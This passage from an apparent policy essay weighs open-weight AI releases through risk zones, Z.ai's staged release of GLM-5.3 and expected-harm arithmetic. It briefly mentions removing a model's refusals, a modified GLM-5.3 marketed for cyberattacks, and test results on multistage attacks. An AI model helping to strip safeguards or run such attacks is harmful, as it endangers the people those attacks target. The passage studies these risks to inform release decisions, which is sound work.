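A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and likely modified versions, such as one with its refusals removed. The developer can then publish the weights with ordinary precautions and documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might give access to vetted researchers, approve individual downloads, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If the developer publishes the weights and then finds that the model belongs in the red zone, only other people's defences can still reduce the risk.

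Tse and colleagues recommend choosing a zone by considering four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how much harm society can absorb. The counts in the two examples are mainly evidence about who might misuse the model. They aren't enough to determine the zone, because the framework relies on an overall judgement and doesn't set a limit on expected deaths or victims.

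The framework also requires developers to suspend any release that crosses a "red line", a level of danger it defines as unacceptable in a field such as biology or hacking. A developer couldn't avoid the suspension by showing that 75% of attackers had a substitute. This rule prevents developers from justifying each release in a series on the grounds that the previous one was nearly as dangerous, but it may also block a release that would add very little harm.

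Most yellow-zone measures stop working once the weights are released, because they depend on the developer controlling access. Staged release can therefore provide more time, but the developer still has to decide whether the risk will be acceptable after the final stage.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They say vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

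This matches Z.ai's announcement of 14 August. *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* (Knight, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model's abilities created "clear dual-use risks" and that selected security partners would evaluate it first. But the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) reported on the same day that every subscriber to Z.ai's coding plan already had access and that anyone could subscribe. Several other coding platforms also offered early access. The partners therefore had first access to the weights or some features, but not to the model as a whole.

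The two accounts may be compatible. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai limited the most sensitive features for building exploits to vetted partners. Z.ai could also still monitor subscribers and cut them off.

Even so, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said the delay was the first case he knew of in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as its reason for withholding weights. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so it isn't neutral. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

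Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and kept to it, so it is hard to tell whether a bad test result would have changed its plans. The permanent conditions are also light. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service. This could slow down a large cloud company but not a criminal using a rented server.

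Z.ai had said it would use the two weeks to limit the model's potential for attacks while keeping its value for defence. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, tested the model in September and judged that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. The framework's green zone also requires acceptable risk from modified versions. Somebody soon marketed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks, so it is hard to see how the model met that condition.

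The stronger argument for the delay is that it gave defenders time. Z.ai launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and eWeek reports that the company listed 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Two weeks is enough time to fix some flaws, but not for everyone to install the fixes.

### Comparing harm with benefits

Comparing deaths with benefits requires a common unit. Righetti values 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, which is also the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. At the same rate, the 1,500 deaths from a single release come to $12.5 billion, with a range of $1.25 billion to $125 billion depending on the estimate of intent. AI of this kind as a whole would reach OpenAI's threshold, but a single release would do so only if intent were close to the top of its range.

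The benefits have to be marginal too, because hospitals, programmers and researchers can also turn to another model. A developer that discounts the harm for substitutes but claims all the benefits overstates the case for release. Suppose the benefits of models like this one were worth $40 billion a year. With the same 75% substitution share and six-month delay, the release would add $5 billion of benefit. The substitution share may differ between benefits and harms, since a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may have fewer alternatives than a criminal with a stolen account.

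In this example, the harm is larger than the benefit at the central value for intent and smaller at the low value, so the decision depends on a quantity nobody can measure well. If the added benefit were $500 million or $200 billion, no value of intent in the range would change the decision. A developer should check whether intent could change the decision before paying for more research on it.

Good figures for the benefits are also scarce. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from a European think tank, cites a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but says that evidence on open-weight models in particular is limited. A total in dollars also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed, and the women in the fake images mostly aren't the people who save money on software.

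### Whether irreversibility calls for a safety margin

A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. CFG argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. It adds that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because a model may pass a dangerous threshold before anyone notices.

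The value of keeping the choice open can be calculated. As an invented example, suppose an equivalent model will appear in a year. Until then, the release has a 90% chance of doing $10 billion more good than harm and a 10% chance of doing $50 billion more harm than good. Either effect builds up evenly over the year.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $4 billion |
| Wait three months, find out which case is true, and publish only if it is the good one | $6.75 billion |
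| Wait three months, find out nothing, and publish | $3 billion |
| Host the model now and withdraw it after three months in the bad case | $7.75 billion |

Publishing now looks worthwhile on average, but waiting is better if the developer learns something from it. Hosting is better still if a hosted model does as much good as an open one. With an open release, the developer would also discover the bad case after three months, but the harm would continue for the other nine. The argument for a safety margin is that a small positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify release if a short wait could prevent the worst outcome.

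The table also supports the opposite view. Waiting costs $1 billion if the developer learns nothing from it, and people can always call for more caution about an uncertain harm. Withholding is only partly reversible, because the lost months of benefit can't be recovered. Defenders may need the model now. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards had stopped American models from helping. If GLM-5.2's release had been delayed for another round of tests, Hugging Face would have had to use something worse.

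Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends largely on what the developer will learn during it. By spending three months trying to remove the safeguards, or timing volunteers, the developer could learn enough to change an estimate for sexual images or hacking. It would learn almost nothing in that time about how many people want to start an epidemic. For that estimate, the better reasons to wait are that tests might show how much the model helps in a laboratory, and that DNA companies might improve their screening. If neither is likely, the developer has to decide how large a chance of catastrophe it will accept, because waiting won't reduce the uncertainty.

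### What to record before release

Nobody can check an estimate afterwards if its assumptions weren't written down. A developer should record the crime, the groups of people, the range for each factor, the tools it used as a baseline and the date. It should also record what it expects to observe and which observations would lead it to revise the estimate.

| Recorded before release | Later observation | Effect on the estimate |
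|---|---|---|
| An equivalent open model will appear in six months | One appears after three months, or none after a year | 750 or 3,000 deaths instead of 1,500 |
| The model can't help people discover new viruses | Tests show that it can | About 6,000 deaths, using Righetti's figure of 50,000 a year for such AI |
| 60% of would-be makers of sexual images could get an equivalent | Interviews with people the police catch suggest 30% | 6,300 victims instead of 3,600 |
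| The model won't make the images much easier to produce | Forum prices for them collapse within weeks | A higher share acting than 8%, unless sellers are just competing harder |
| Removing the safeguards will take skilled people months | Somebody uploads a modified version in the first week | More people able to misuse the model, sooner |

Capability is the easiest part to check, and it sometimes surprises developers. Z.ai wrote in its model card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than it had expected during training. The model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training on a base that was already public. A developer who had recorded a worst case for GLM-5.2 in June would have had a strong test of it by August. In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once,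 the best result it had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A result like that should raise p for skilled attackers, but it shouldn't change m without evidence that more people are trying.

Intent is the hardest to check. The 13 lone-attacker cases in the Maryland database come to about 0.4 a year. If the number of attempts doubled and the same share came to light, there would be 0.8 a year, and it could take well over a decade to distinguish the increase from chance. A year without any cases would therefore mean very little, though several in one year would be a clear warning. The count also can't show how common intent was to begin with, because many attempts that rarely come to light could produce the same count as a few that often come to light.

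Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs of misuse, such as misuse of similar hosted models, modified versions on public sites, and incident reports that companies share. They also advise developers to retest a model after any substantial change to its training or tools. If these signs show an estimate was too low, the developer can warn software maintainers, banks or DNA companies, and ask hosting sites to remove the worst modified versions. It can also correct the estimate's inputs before deciding whether to publish the next model.
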